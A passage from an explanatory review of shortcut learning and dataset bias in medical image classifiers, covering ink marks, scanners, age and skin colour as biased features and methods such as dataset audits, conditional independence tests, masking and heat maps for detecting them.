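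An experiment shows how labelling errors in one group reach patients. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took collections of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, and split the patients by age, sex, race or skin type. This gave them eleven pairings of a dataset with a patient characteristic. In each, they relabelled a random quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them against the correct labels. Their explanation starts from this identity:

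$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the diagnosis and $a$ the patient's group. The last factor measures how well the image reveals the group. If the image doesn't reveal the group at all, the network has to apply one average rule to everybody, and most of the labels behind that rule are correct. If the image reveals the group clearly, the network can use one group's corrupted labels to learn a separate rule for that group.

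The results fit this account. Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy when a network identified the group with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group as its members became easier to identify. Sex was easy to identify from chest X-rays (AUC 0.98 or more) and hard from retinal photographs (0.64).

*No Fair Lunch* suggests judging whether a link is legitimate by asking whether it will persist in an unbiased setting, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would approve of using it. If the link is legitimate, ordinary training is probably suitable. If not, the remedy depends on the type of disparity. Developers can often correct an unfair difference in prevalence by collecting more data or rebalancing what they have, but they may have to redo inconsistent labels.

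### What a broken link does to a score

A short calculation shows how a biased feature can change a diagnosis. It uses odds, which are the probability that a lesion is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign. If 2% of lesions are malignant, the odds before anyone looks at the lesion (the prior odds) are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A likelihood ratio is the frequency of a sign among cancers divided by its frequency among benign lesions. The odds after taking the evidence into account (the posterior odds) are:

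$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_{\text{appearance}} \times LR_{\text{feature}}$$

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the appearance and the feature are independent given the diagnosis. For ink, this means marked melanomas look no more suspicious than unmarked ones, and likewise for benign lesions.

Suppose that ink marks appear beside 80% of the melanomas in the training data and 20% of the benign lesions. A mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the absence of a mark has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A network that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give the following scores:

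| Lesion | Ratio for appearance | Ratio for ink | Score using ink | Score ignoring ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 5 | 4 | 29% | 9% |
| Unmarked | 20 | 0.25 | 9% | 29% |

If the clinic flags every lesion that scores 20% or more, the marked lesion causes a false alarm. The unmarked lesion scores below 20% and isn't flagged, but 29% of lesions that look like it are cancers, and the clinic would miss them. The unmarked lesion looks four times as suspicious as the marked one, but the ink makes the network score the marked one higher.

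The last column is correct only if the marks carry no information in the new clinic, perhaps because a nurse draws them to show which mole to photograph. If the link is weaker there, with marks beside 60% of melanomas and 30% of benign lesions, the correct scores are 17% for the marked lesion and 19% for the unmarked one. Flagging the marked lesion would still be wrong, but clearing the unmarked one would now be right, by a narrow margin.

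The example probably exaggerates the effect of ink. Dermatologists tend to mark lesions that look suspicious, so a mark partly repeats what the appearance already shows, and a well-fitted network would give the mark less weight.

The same formula corrects for prevalence. If a classifier's scores are calibrated to the share of breast masses that are malignant at Duke, a mass that scores 60% there should score 38% at Emory. This holds only if nothing but prevalence changed, and other things also changed at Emory.

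### Ink marks and scanners

Ink is an easy case for this view. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings among the features that earlier research has shown to induce shortcuts. As with the drawn scales, the link between ink and diagnosis disappears if the classifier is used before the dermatologist examines the patient. The hospital that supplied the training images might keep marking lesions for years, but even there the dermatologist would learn from the mark only that a colleague had been worried.

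Links between scanners and disease usually come from how hospitals buy scanners and schedule patients. Castro and colleagues imagine a team that trains a prostate cancer classifier on research scans, taken mostly of younger men with a powerful 3-tesla MRI scanner. Hospitals then use it on patients with a different age distribution, scanned with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Because the scanner and the patients changed together, the classifier may treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

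This is a thought experiment, but similar links exist in real data. According to *ShortKit-ML*, earlier work showed that the scanner model can strongly predict which X-rays are labelled as hip fractures. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large networks on 99,392 pieces of tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the images more by centre than by tissue type. When the testers deliberately linked centres with diagnoses, networks with better access to technical cues made more errors.

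A classifier can also rely on the scanner for a good reason. The same tumour may look sharper and brighter on one scanner than on another, so the classifier may need to recognise the scanner to interpret the tumour correctly, without treating the scanner itself as evidence of cancer. Statisticians call this effect modification, which means that one feature changes what another indicates. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a classifier to ignore such a feature can remove a real shortcut, suppress a legitimate adjustment, or both.

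### Age and skin colour

Age is the hard case because it is both a biased feature and a real risk factor for many diseases. Reimers and colleagues found that most of the skin classifiers they tested used age, and they count it among the "indicators of biases introduced in the data acquisition process". *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* also names age, sex and race as unintended predictors of a diagnosis. Müller and Berens define a shortcut as a cue with no causal relation to the task. That definition would seem to exempt age wherever it raises the risk of disease, but they include demographic imbalances among the sources of shortcuts.

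*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* warns that age may be causally linked to the diagnosis, which makes it hard to tell whether a shortcut causes a classifier's unequal results. Jones and colleagues think classifiers should learn the effect of age on Alzheimer's disease.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two things as one: the effect of age on risk, and the ages of the people who happen to be in the archive. Suppose that children have 1% of a clinic's melanomas and 10% of its benign moles. Being a child then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. In an archive that has absorbed a large study of children's moles, the shares might be 1% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.02. These figures are invented. With the same prevalence of 2%, two children's moles would score as follows:

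| Ratio for appearance | Ignoring age | Using the clinic's ratio | Using the archive's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 150 | 75% | 23% | 6% |

At a threshold of 20%, a classifier that ignored age would flag the less suspicious mole and could send a child with a 3% risk for a biopsy. A classifier that used the archive's ratio would clear the more suspicious mole, whose actual risk is 23%. Age is linked to risk in the direction the archive shows, but less strongly, so a classifier should use age but give it less weight than the archive suggests. A yes-or-no decision about the feature would not allow for that adjustment.

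The strength is easier to check if the classifier receives age as a separate input. Castro and colleagues recommend this when hospitals differ in their patients' ages. Without that input, the network has to guess age from the image. On one skin dataset, Jones and Glocker found that networks could tell patients under 60 from older ones with an AUC of only 0.80.

Age can also change what a sign means. Some brain shrinkage is normal in old age but worrying in a younger person. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* warns that an Alzheimer's classifier that uses only shrinkage may do worse on younger adults who have the disease and on older adults who don't.

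*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines training methods that prevent a network from encoding a patient's group. It proves that, if future patients resemble the training patients, such a method can't remove information that ordinary training would have used without losing something that helps with the diagnosis. Ordinary training would have used that information only because it was predictive, and that information will be just as predictive for similar patients.

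Their experiments on the same eleven pairings were consistent with this. Removing group information left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups. They then added artificial bias to the training data and tested on data without it. In these tests, removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias had changed how the disease looked and the group was easy to identify. This supports the idea that the cause of a bias matters, but the evidence is imperfect. They treated the original datasets as unbiased, and they acknowledge that artificial biases are unlikely to match the complexity of real ones.

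Skin colour may be linked to a diagnosis in several ways at once. The link may reflect a real difference in risk, or only a difference in who could reach the clinics that supplied the images. Skin colour also affects how a lesion looks, since the same redness or brown pigment stands out less on dark skin. A supporter of the feature-by-feature view could allow a classifier to use skin colour in reading the lesion, but require separate evidence from the population of the clinic using it before letting skin colour change its starting estimate of risk. Training a network to do one without the other is much harder than setting that rule. Jones and colleagues write in *No Fair Lunch* that they know of no image-analysis method that can handle legitimate and illegitimate links at the same time.

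### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Deciding feature by feature requires knowing why a feature predicts the disease, which is often impossible to learn from a dataset alone. In each row of the table of disparities, the two examples have different causes but can produce the same patterns in the data. Jones and colleagues emphasise this themselves, and Castro and colleagues call identifying the assumptions "the real challenge". Two teams could draw different diagrams for the same archive, one with age as a cause of the disease and the other with age as a by-product of recruitment, and the data might not be enough to tell which is right.

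*Causality-Guided Machine Learning for Retinoblastoma Survival Prediction* used an algorithm to infer a causal diagram from the records of patients with retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye. The algorithm left two connections unresolved, one with three possible forms and one with two, so six diagrams fitted the data equally well. Only one of those connections affected which features to keep. A developer therefore needs to resolve only the parts of a diagram that would change the decision.

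Some of those parts are easy to check outside the dataset. A developer can ask a clinic's staff who draws on patients' skin, and when. With data from several hospitals, the developer can also calculate the likelihood ratio for ink at each one. If it is 4 at one hospital and 1 at another, the link is unstable, whichever diagram is correct. Similar ratios at five hospitals would be encouraging, though staff at a sixth might still use ink differently.

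The other two views also rely on assumptions. Someone who judges a classifier by its test results assumes that the next hospital will resemble the ones in the test. Someone who wants every demographic feature removed assumes that none of them carries useful medical information. A diagram at least makes such assumptions visible, so a dermatologist can dispute them. But a developer who wants to keep a profitable feature can draw a diagram that justifies it, so someone without a stake in the product should review the diagram.

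### Stable links that still cause harm

A link that holds in every hospital can still lead to unequal errors. Suppose the classifier in the children's moles example uses the clinic's correct ratio of 0.1. A child's mole then needs an appearance ratio of about 123 to reach the 20% threshold, while an adult's needs only about 11. So the classifier will probably miss a larger share of children's melanomas than of adults', even though its scores are accurate.

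The clinic could lower the threshold for children, but at a risk of 3% it would perform about 33 biopsies for each cancer it found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a biopsy does and how many years of life a missed cancer takes, and we can't determine that from a causal diagram. Equal error rates aren't a reliable goal either, because developers can achieve them by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best. Jones and colleagues add that a disease which looks different in two groups may simply be harder to detect in one of them. So unequal error rates don't prove that a classifier uses a feature wrongly, but patients in the group with more missed cancers have good reason to ask about them.

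A legitimate feature can also hide a classifier's inability to read the lesion. Suppose that 80% of melanoma patients and 30% of patients with benign lesions are over 60. A program that used only age and flagged everyone over 60 would have an AUC of 0.75, slightly better than the rule based on coloured patches. The link between age and melanoma could be biological and hold everywhere, yet a dermatologist would learn nothing new from the program. Among patients in the same age group, its AUC would be 0.5. A developer who defends a classifier's use of age should therefore also show that the classifier can distinguish melanomas from benign lesions in patients of similar age.

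## How to tell whether a classifier uses a biased feature

People need to know whether a skin classifier uses a patient's age, or a ruler at the edge of the photograph, before they can argue about whether it should. Reading the network's weights doesn't help, because none of those millions of numbers stands for "ruler". The most direct evidence comes from changing one feature and checking whether the score changes, as Nauta and colleagues did when they pasted coloured patches next to melanomas. This works only for features that a developer already suspects and can edit, and a patient's age can't be edited in a photograph this way. Researchers have therefore developed less direct methods that cover more features but provide weaker evidence.

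### Auditing the dataset

A network can learn to use a feature as a shortcut only if the feature predicts the diagnosis and leaves some trace in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that measures both conditions. Developers can apply it before training any diagnostic classifier.

The utility of a feature $A$ is the amount by which knowing it reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis $Y$:

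$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the feature, and $H(Y \mid A)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the moles in a dataset are malignant, the entropy is 1 bit. Checking for a ruler would remove the whole bit if rulers appeared beside every malignant mole and no benign one, but would remove nothing if they appeared equally often beside both. Drenkow and colleagues adjust this reduction for chance and rescale it so that a perfect predictor has a utility of 1.

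Detectability measures how well a network can predict the feature from the image. Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network to predict the feature, then calculate how much its predictions on images it didn't train on reveal about the true values. For skin images, they do this separately for benign and malignant lesions. Otherwise, if most melanoma patients in the archive were old, a network could predict "old" by detecting melanoma, and age would seem more detectable than it is.

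Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this danger in *Data AUDIT* with a made-up artefact. They labelled some skin images as having the artefact, choosing malignant ones more often, but left the images unchanged. Networks predicted the label well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions, which were more likely to have the label. When the researchers took the diagnosis into account, the artefact no longer appeared detectable.

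Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 images that ISIC released in 2019:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have no medical meaning and are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues had cropped and resized every picture to the same dimensions, so the networks must have detected the original format from other traces in the pixels.

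To find out how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect a classifier, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, easily visible mark to the images and trained classifiers with the mark's utility set to various levels. They then tested the classifiers on images where the mark always accompanied the opposite diagnosis. At the utilities they had measured for the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to an upper limit, since real traces are harder to see than the mark and a complete reversal is unlikely in a clinic.

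An audit of this kind lists features that might be biased. A feature with high utility and high detectability may still be a valid sign of the disease, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts. The audit also covers only features that somebody has recorded. The seven attributes in the table did not include patches, rulers or ink. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers and ink in an older collection of 10,015 skin images because extra public records showed which images contained them. In that collection, the source of the image ranked as a greater concern than either.

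A dataset audit also cannot distinguish between two classifiers trained on the same images when only one of them uses the camera as a feature. Telling them apart requires examining the classifiers themselves.

### Recovering a feature from inside the network

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that networks could predict patients' race very accurately from medical images, including kinds of images that nobody expected to reveal it. This raised the worry that networks that diagnose disease might infer a patient's race as a step toward the diagnosis.

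To check a trained diagnostic network for information about a feature such as race or sex, researchers replace its final layer with a new one and train only that layer to predict the feature. If the new layer succeeds, the network's internal values contain information about the feature. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) applies this procedure and warns that a positive result does not establish whether the network's diagnoses depend on that information, because the original final layer may have ignored it.

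Drenkow and colleagues, for example, recovered patients' sex from a trained skin classifier with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.77, where guessing would give about 0.5. But sex had a utility of only 0.003 in their skin dataset, so using it could hardly have improved the classifier's predictions. The classifier presumably encoded body hair, skin texture and similar details for other reasons, and together these reveal a patient's sex.

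In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) try to determine whether a classifier uses a characteristic it encodes, such as age. They train a series of networks that encode age more or less strongly, and they check whether differences in performance between age groups grow and shrink with the encoding. If the differences stay the same, the encoded age is probably not causing them. With this method, a developer has to train many networks to learn about one feature.

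Automatic checks on a network's internal values can also report shortcuts that don't exist. *ShortKit-ML* describes a trial of twelve such checks on artificial data, in which three reported a shortcut every time, even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven of the twelve to report a shortcut removed the false alarms, but this rule would have missed the weakest shortcut in the trial, which only five checks reported. The three unreliable checks also affect results on real X-rays. In networks applied to one large collection, six to eight of thirteen checks detected patients' sex, compared with three to five of ten when those three were excluded.

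### Testing for dependence within each diagnosis

A classifier's score will correlate with age in most archives even if the classifier ignores age. Older patients have more melanomas, and any good classifier scores melanomas higher. In their tests of skin classifiers, Reimers and colleagues got round this by asking whether the prediction $\hat{Y}$ still depends on the feature $X$ among patients with the same true diagnosis $Y$:

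$$X \not\perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y$$

The reasoning relies on a causal diagram of how people build a classifier, in which a feature and a prediction can be connected through the diagnosis, which influences both, or through the classifier. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the diagnosis can't produce a correlation, so any remaining correlation must come through the classifier.

These four imaginary patients show the difference:

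| Diagnosis | Age | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Benign | 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Malignant | 60 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Malignant | 80 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both classifiers score older patients higher overall. If we subtract each diagnosis's average age and average score from its patients' ages and scores, the ages become −10, +10, −10 and +10. Classifier A's scores all become 0, so they no longer vary with age. Classifier B's scores become −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, exactly in proportion to the ages.

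Real data are noisier, so Reimers and colleagues use three statistics to decide whether a dependence is real. One of them, partial correlation, follows the steps above, then fits a straight line to the remaining scores and ages and calculates the share of the variation in those scores that the line explains. To see how large a share could arise by chance, they shuffle the values a thousand times and repeat the calculation each time. They accept the dependence if the real share exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones. This statistic is easy to interpret, but it misses curved relationships, such as when a classifier scores both children and the very old lower than everyone else.

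The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) can detect curved relationships. It trains decision trees, which make predictions through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and checks whether one quantity helps predict the other. It is quick, but it fails in some known cases.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works with pairs of images. Roughly, it measures whether two images that are similar in the feature also tend to be similar in their scores:

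$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_{\hat{Y}} H)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{Y}}$ are tables of how similar each pair of images is in the feature and in the score (after subtracting the averages for each diagnosis), and $H$ centres the tables. The trace, tr, adds up the agreement between them. HSIC can detect dependence of any shape, but its result depends on how the analyst defines "similar", and the tables grow so fast with the number of images that Reimers and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000.

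The three statistics often gave conflicting results, so Reimers and colleagues reported that a classifier used a feature if at least two of the three indicated a dependence.

Reimers and colleagues first tried the vote on four features that should be useless for diagnosis: the lesion's angle in the picture, its symmetry about a randomly chosen line, the image's position in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting-recognition program assigns to the lesion's outline. They tested each feature on 23 classifiers, for a total of 92 tests. They report two detections by the vote, although their detailed results seem to contain a third, for random symmetry. The vote was useful because HSIC alone gave 12 detections, when a statistic with a 1% error rate should give about one.

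Both of the counted detections concern an image's position in the archive, and they may not be errors. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the classifier may have responded to differences between sources. Pavlak and colleagues audited the same collection, HAM10000, and ranked the source as the greatest concern.

These are the majority votes for the features that matter:

| Feature | Classifiers that used it, out of 23 |
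|---|---|
| Coloured patches | 22 |
| Patient's age | 20 |
| Lesion's border | 15 |
| Skin colour | 14 |
| Lesion's asymmetry | 9 |
| Number of colours in the lesion | 6 |
| Number of fine structures in the lesion | 6 |
| Patient's sex | 4 |

The table understates how much the classifiers use medical features, because six of them look for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that the ABCD rule wasn't designed to detect. All nine classifiers that look only for melanoma used both border and asymmetry, two of the signs dermatologists check. The same nine also relied on patches, and such a mix is more common than relying only on biased features or only on medical ones.

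The 23 classifiers are not fully independent. Eight are separate outputs of one group of networks, and the other fifteen use just three network designs, with different ways of combining predictions. A completely different design might give a different result.

The vote also gives only a yes-or-no result on whether a classifier uses a feature. With thousands of images, the tests can detect even a tiny dependence, and the vote doesn't show whether a patch shifts the score by 0.01 or 0.5. For the fine structures, HSIC found a dependence in 20 classifiers, while partial correlation found one in only four. Reimers and colleagues think this is because lesions with many structures are harder to classify, which makes the score less certain without moving it towards any particular diagnosis. A hospital would worry much less about this than about a feature that pushes the scores of melanomas below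 the threshold.

The result for patches also doesn't measure how the classifier would score a melanoma next to a patch. No melanoma in the archive has a patch, so the result comes entirely from comparing benign lesions with each other.

### When a correlated feature is responsible

The test can also identify the wrong feature. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 to the score of any lesion on visibly sun-damaged skin, and age affects its score in no other way. Among patients with benign lesions, 60% of those over 60 have sun damage, compared with 20% of younger patients. The older patients will then score 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04, higher on average. In a large dataset, all three statistics could detect this difference, and the vote would indicate that the classifier uses age, even though an old patient and a young patient with equally damaged skin would get the same score.

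The distinction matters when the classifier is used in a different population. In a cloudy country where old people's skin has had little sun, it would not treat older patients differently, and correcting for age would make it worse.

Reimers and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method treats an image's features as carrying no information about one another, but features that people can name usually do. For example, a longer border usually means a larger lesion. To measure the border's shape independently of its size, they used $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A$ is the lesion's area and $P$ its perimeter. This equals 1 for a circle of any size and falls as the outline becomes more ragged.

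They had no such solution for skin colour. They measured it from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each photograph. The colour of that square also varies with the lighting and the camera, so the 14 classifiers that "used skin colour" may have responded partly to either of those.

A coarse diagnostic label can cause the same error. The label "malignant" covers both early and advanced cancers. If older patients in the archive tend to have more advanced melanomas, a classifier that uses only the lesion will give them higher scores than younger patients with the same label, and the test will wrongly indicate that it uses age.

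Drenkow and colleagues found clearly entangled features outside imaging, in a dataset for detecting stigmatising language in doctors' notes. In two of its three tasks, the clinic's specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A classifier that recognised only the specialty would therefore seem to use race and sex. Earlier research on the same notes suggested that the networks did roughly this, since they probably encoded neither race nor sex beyond what the specialty explained.

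A developer who has recorded the suspected correlated feature, such as sun damage or specialty, can hold it fixed along with the diagnosis and repeat the test. Otherwise the developer has to edit the image. Nauta and colleagues did this in a similar classifier and confirmed the finding about patches, so that finding is better supported than the one about age. Reimers and colleagues' result shows at most that the scores depend on age or on something visible that accompanies it. A supporter of the feature-by-feature view would need to know which before deciding whether the link is legitimate.

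### Covering the lesion

A researcher can also test for biased features without first listing the possible ones, by hiding the part of the image that contains the disease and checking whether a network can still make the diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesion in stages. They blacked it out along its outline, then covered it with a rectangle to hide the outline, and finally enlarged small rectangles to 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They trained and tested new networks at each stage. They also trained one on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. With the large rectangles the AUC was 0.71, and they concluded that the networks were using traces of how people had taken the photographs.

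Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reply that the rectangles revealed the lesion's size. Without using a network, they took the fraction of the image the lesion covers as the probability of melanoma. This alone gave an AUC of 0.72 on their ISIC test images. Since dermatologists also consider a mole's diameter, Bolelli and colleagues argue that a network could do as well as Bissoto's without any bias in the data.

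The objection is partly right. Bissoto and colleagues kept any rectangle that had to be larger than 250 pixels to cover its lesion, so the largest lesions still had the largest rectangles. But 0.71 shouldn't be compared with 0.72, which is based on the exact size of every lesion. When Bolelli and colleagues used rectangles that covered at least 70% of the picture, as Bissoto and colleagues had, the AUC was only 0.62. Something besides lesion size probably contributed to the 0.71, although the comparison is rough because the two groups used different sets of images.

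It is also unclear whether a lesion's size in the picture counts as medical information. The photographs were taken at different magnifications, and few contain a ruler, so a mole that fills the frame may be large or may just be close to the lens. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that malignant lesions fill the frame more often because they are hard to fit in. If so, size in the picture depends on both the lesion and the camera, and the same lesion could appear larger or smaller in a clinic that uses another lens.

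Bolelli and colleagues then removed other signs of melanoma one at a time and retrained the network after each change. The AUC was 0.967 on intact images, 0.945 after they made lesions more symmetrical, 0.961 after they covered the borders and 0.956 after they removed colour. When they cropped or padded the pictures so that every lesion took up the same share of the picture, the AUC was 0.972. They conclude that networks learn the medically important features and can still classify lesions when any one of them is missing.

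The evidence from Bolelli and colleagues has the same weakness as the evidence they criticise, because both come from retrained networks. Retraining a network without colour shows that a good diagnosis is possible without colour, but not how much the original network used it. Bolelli and colleagues claim that the published case for strong bias is inconsistent, not that the archive is free of bias. On the covered lesions, they have shown that this case is weaker than it looked.

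### The test at a hospital in Modena

Bolelli and colleagues also tested their network on 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena, none of which had been used to train it. Rulers appear in 7% of these images, ink in 1.9% and coloured patches in none. The network's AUC was 0.967 on the archive and 0.798 on the Modena images. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 72% of the melanomas in the archive and 50% of those in Modena.

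Bolelli and colleagues consider the network's AUC of 0.798 satisfactory. It is still above the 0.67 that German dermatologists scored on a different set of images, and networks lose accuracy on new data even in tasks where nobody suspects a medical shortcut. Bolelli and colleagues cite a loss of up to 40% in recognizing handwritten digits. Cameras, lighting and the position of the lesion all vary between hospitals. On this interpretation, the network learned real signs of melanoma and needs some further training on local images before use.

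The same numbers are also consistent with the network using shortcuts. It lost more than a third of its advantage over chance at a hospital where the archive's best-known artefacts are rare or absent.

The composition of the archive data adds to this suspicion. Bolelli and colleagues merged the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections, in which melanomas make up 17.8% and 1.8% of the images respectively. A rule that ranked every 2019 image above every 2020 image, without using the lesion, would therefore have an AUC of about 0.75 on the merged data. Nobody has shown that the network learned this rule. But the audits found that networks can easily recognise an image's source or format, and this cue would have been useless in Modena.

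The fall in AUC is compatible with both accounts. To choose between them, a researcher would have to know which features the network used, and they can't learn that from the overall score at a new hospital.

### X-rays without lungs and eyes without the optic disc

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) improved on the masking experiments by testing networks trained on whole images as well as retrained ones, and by asking a doctor to try the same task.

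In one study, researchers trained networks to recognise five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, lower than those networks on each condition. So the area outside the rectangle contained useful information beyond those three facts.

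The networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for three of the five conditions, including pneumonia. This is stronger evidence than Bissoto and colleagues had, because it comes from ordinary classifiers, not ones that had to learn from the background.

A classifier can give suspicious results on masked X-rays even if it doesn't use a biased feature. It may fail on an X-ray with everything but the lungs blacked out because the image looks like nothing in the training data. Some of the area outside the lungs is also medically relevant, since the heart lies between them and fluid can collect around them. Performance rose sharply when Sourget and colleagues kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline.

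A radiology resident with five years of experience looked at 75 images, whole and masked. The images without lungs included 35 cases of disease, and he found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. He would probably have found more if medical signs had remained in plain view. However, he was one person with little practice at reading X-rays without lungs, whereas the retrained networks had seen thousands. Networks can also use real signs of disease that people can't see.

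Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 retinal photographs, looking for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors diagnose it partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Here the results looked reassuring, with an AUC of 0.68 on whole images, 0.78 with only the disc visible, and 0.58 or less with the disc hidden.

Then they varied how much of the image around the disc the mask covered. When they slightly enlarged the visible area only for patients with glaucoma, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the apparent size of the disc. Doctors look at the size of the pale cup inside the disc relative to the disc, and a large disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Disc size differs between populations, so a network that relies on it could misdiagnose people from groups that the training data barely covers.

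Masking can miss a shortcut inside the medically important area. For example, it could miss a skin classifier's reliance on the way a camera renders brown, because that colour is in the lesion itself.

### Features that a heat map cannot show

Many developers use saliency maps, also called heat maps, to look for shortcuts. If the map highlights a ruler in the image, the developer has found a possible shortcut within seconds.

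A heat map can only highlight regions of an image, so it can't show whether a classifier uses a feature that has no region of its own. Of the twelve features that Reimers and colleagues tested, only the coloured patches occupy a region that a map could highlight. Asymmetry is a relation between two halves of a lesion, and a map could colour the whole lesion whether the network compared the halves or measured the average shade of brown. A patient's age shows in hair, wrinkles and skin texture all over the photograph, and the noise that a particular scanner adds is in every pixel.

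Sourget and colleagues applied SHAP to the glaucoma networks. SHAP hides parts of an image in many combinations to calculate how much each part contributes to the score. The resulting maps highlighted the optic disc, the part of the image an ophthalmologist would want the networks to use. Only the experiment with the masks showed that the networks might be using the wrong property of the disc.

SHAP worked better on chest X-rays of patients with pacemakers. It showed that the network used both the heart and the pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Patients with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, but the device doesn't cause the condition. On X-rays without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge where Sourget and colleagues saw nothing of interest, so a developer would know from them that something was wrong but not what to fix.

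Each map also explains only one decision, so to learn about the classifier as a whole, a developer has to look through many maps and judge what they have in common. People tend to see what they expect when they do this. Bolelli and colleagues, who used maps to argue that networks attend to the borders of moles, concede that such readings are subjective and can't support general conclusions on their own.

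Explanation methods may miss shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested whether these methods could expose artificial cues planted in the images used to train networks. The methods could help someone who already knew which cue to look for, but they were much less useful to someone who didn't, especially when the cue had no distinct shape or place, such as a slight blur in the background.

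### What each finding entitles a developer to claim

Suppose a developer suspects that a skin classifier uses rulers. The wording of the developer's report to a hospital should depend on the evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers predict melanoma in the dataset, and a network can detect them | A classifier trained on these images could learn to use rulers | Whether this one did |
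| A new final layer can recover rulers from the classifier's internal values | The classifier's internal values contain information about rulers | Whether that information affects the score |
| Among lesions with the same diagnosis, scores vary with rulers | The score depends on rulers or on something that accompanies them | Which of these it is, and how large the effect is |
| A network retrained on covered lesions beats chance | The rest of the picture contains clues to the diagnosis | Whether the clues are rulers, and whether the original classifier uses them |
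| Heat maps highlight rulers | In those images, the score probably depends on that area | What about the area matters, and what happens in other images |
| Adding or erasing a ruler changes the score | The classifier uses rulers in images like these | How many patients it will misdiagnose as a result |

Negative results need more careful interpretation. Most tests in the table check only for a feature that somebody has already thought of, so a classifier that passes tests for patches, rulers and ink may still use traces of which camera took the image. Masking and heat maps are the exceptions, because they can raise a suspicion without a named feature. Even when a feature has been named, a test can miss its use if the sample is too small or the statistic detects only straight-line relationships.

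Developers can therefore identify some of the shortcuts a classifier uses, but not all. If the shortcut is a visible object that they can name and edit, they can establish with some confidence that the classifier uses it. They can also establish that the score varies with age, sex or skin colour, but often not why. For features that nobody has thought of, they have only hints. It would therefore be practical to require developers to test for a published list of known artefacts before release. Requiring them to prove that a classifier uses no shortcuts would amount to a ban, because no current method can prove this.

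## What happens when the biased feature changes

If a developer has confirmed that a skin classifier uses ink marks, a hospital considering it will want to know how many patients it will misdiagnose because of the ink. That number depends on more than how much the ink changes the score. A classifier that relies heavily on ink may make few mistakes in a hospital where doctors mark only melanomas. Even a small effect can cause many mistakes if a lot of scores are close to the threshold.

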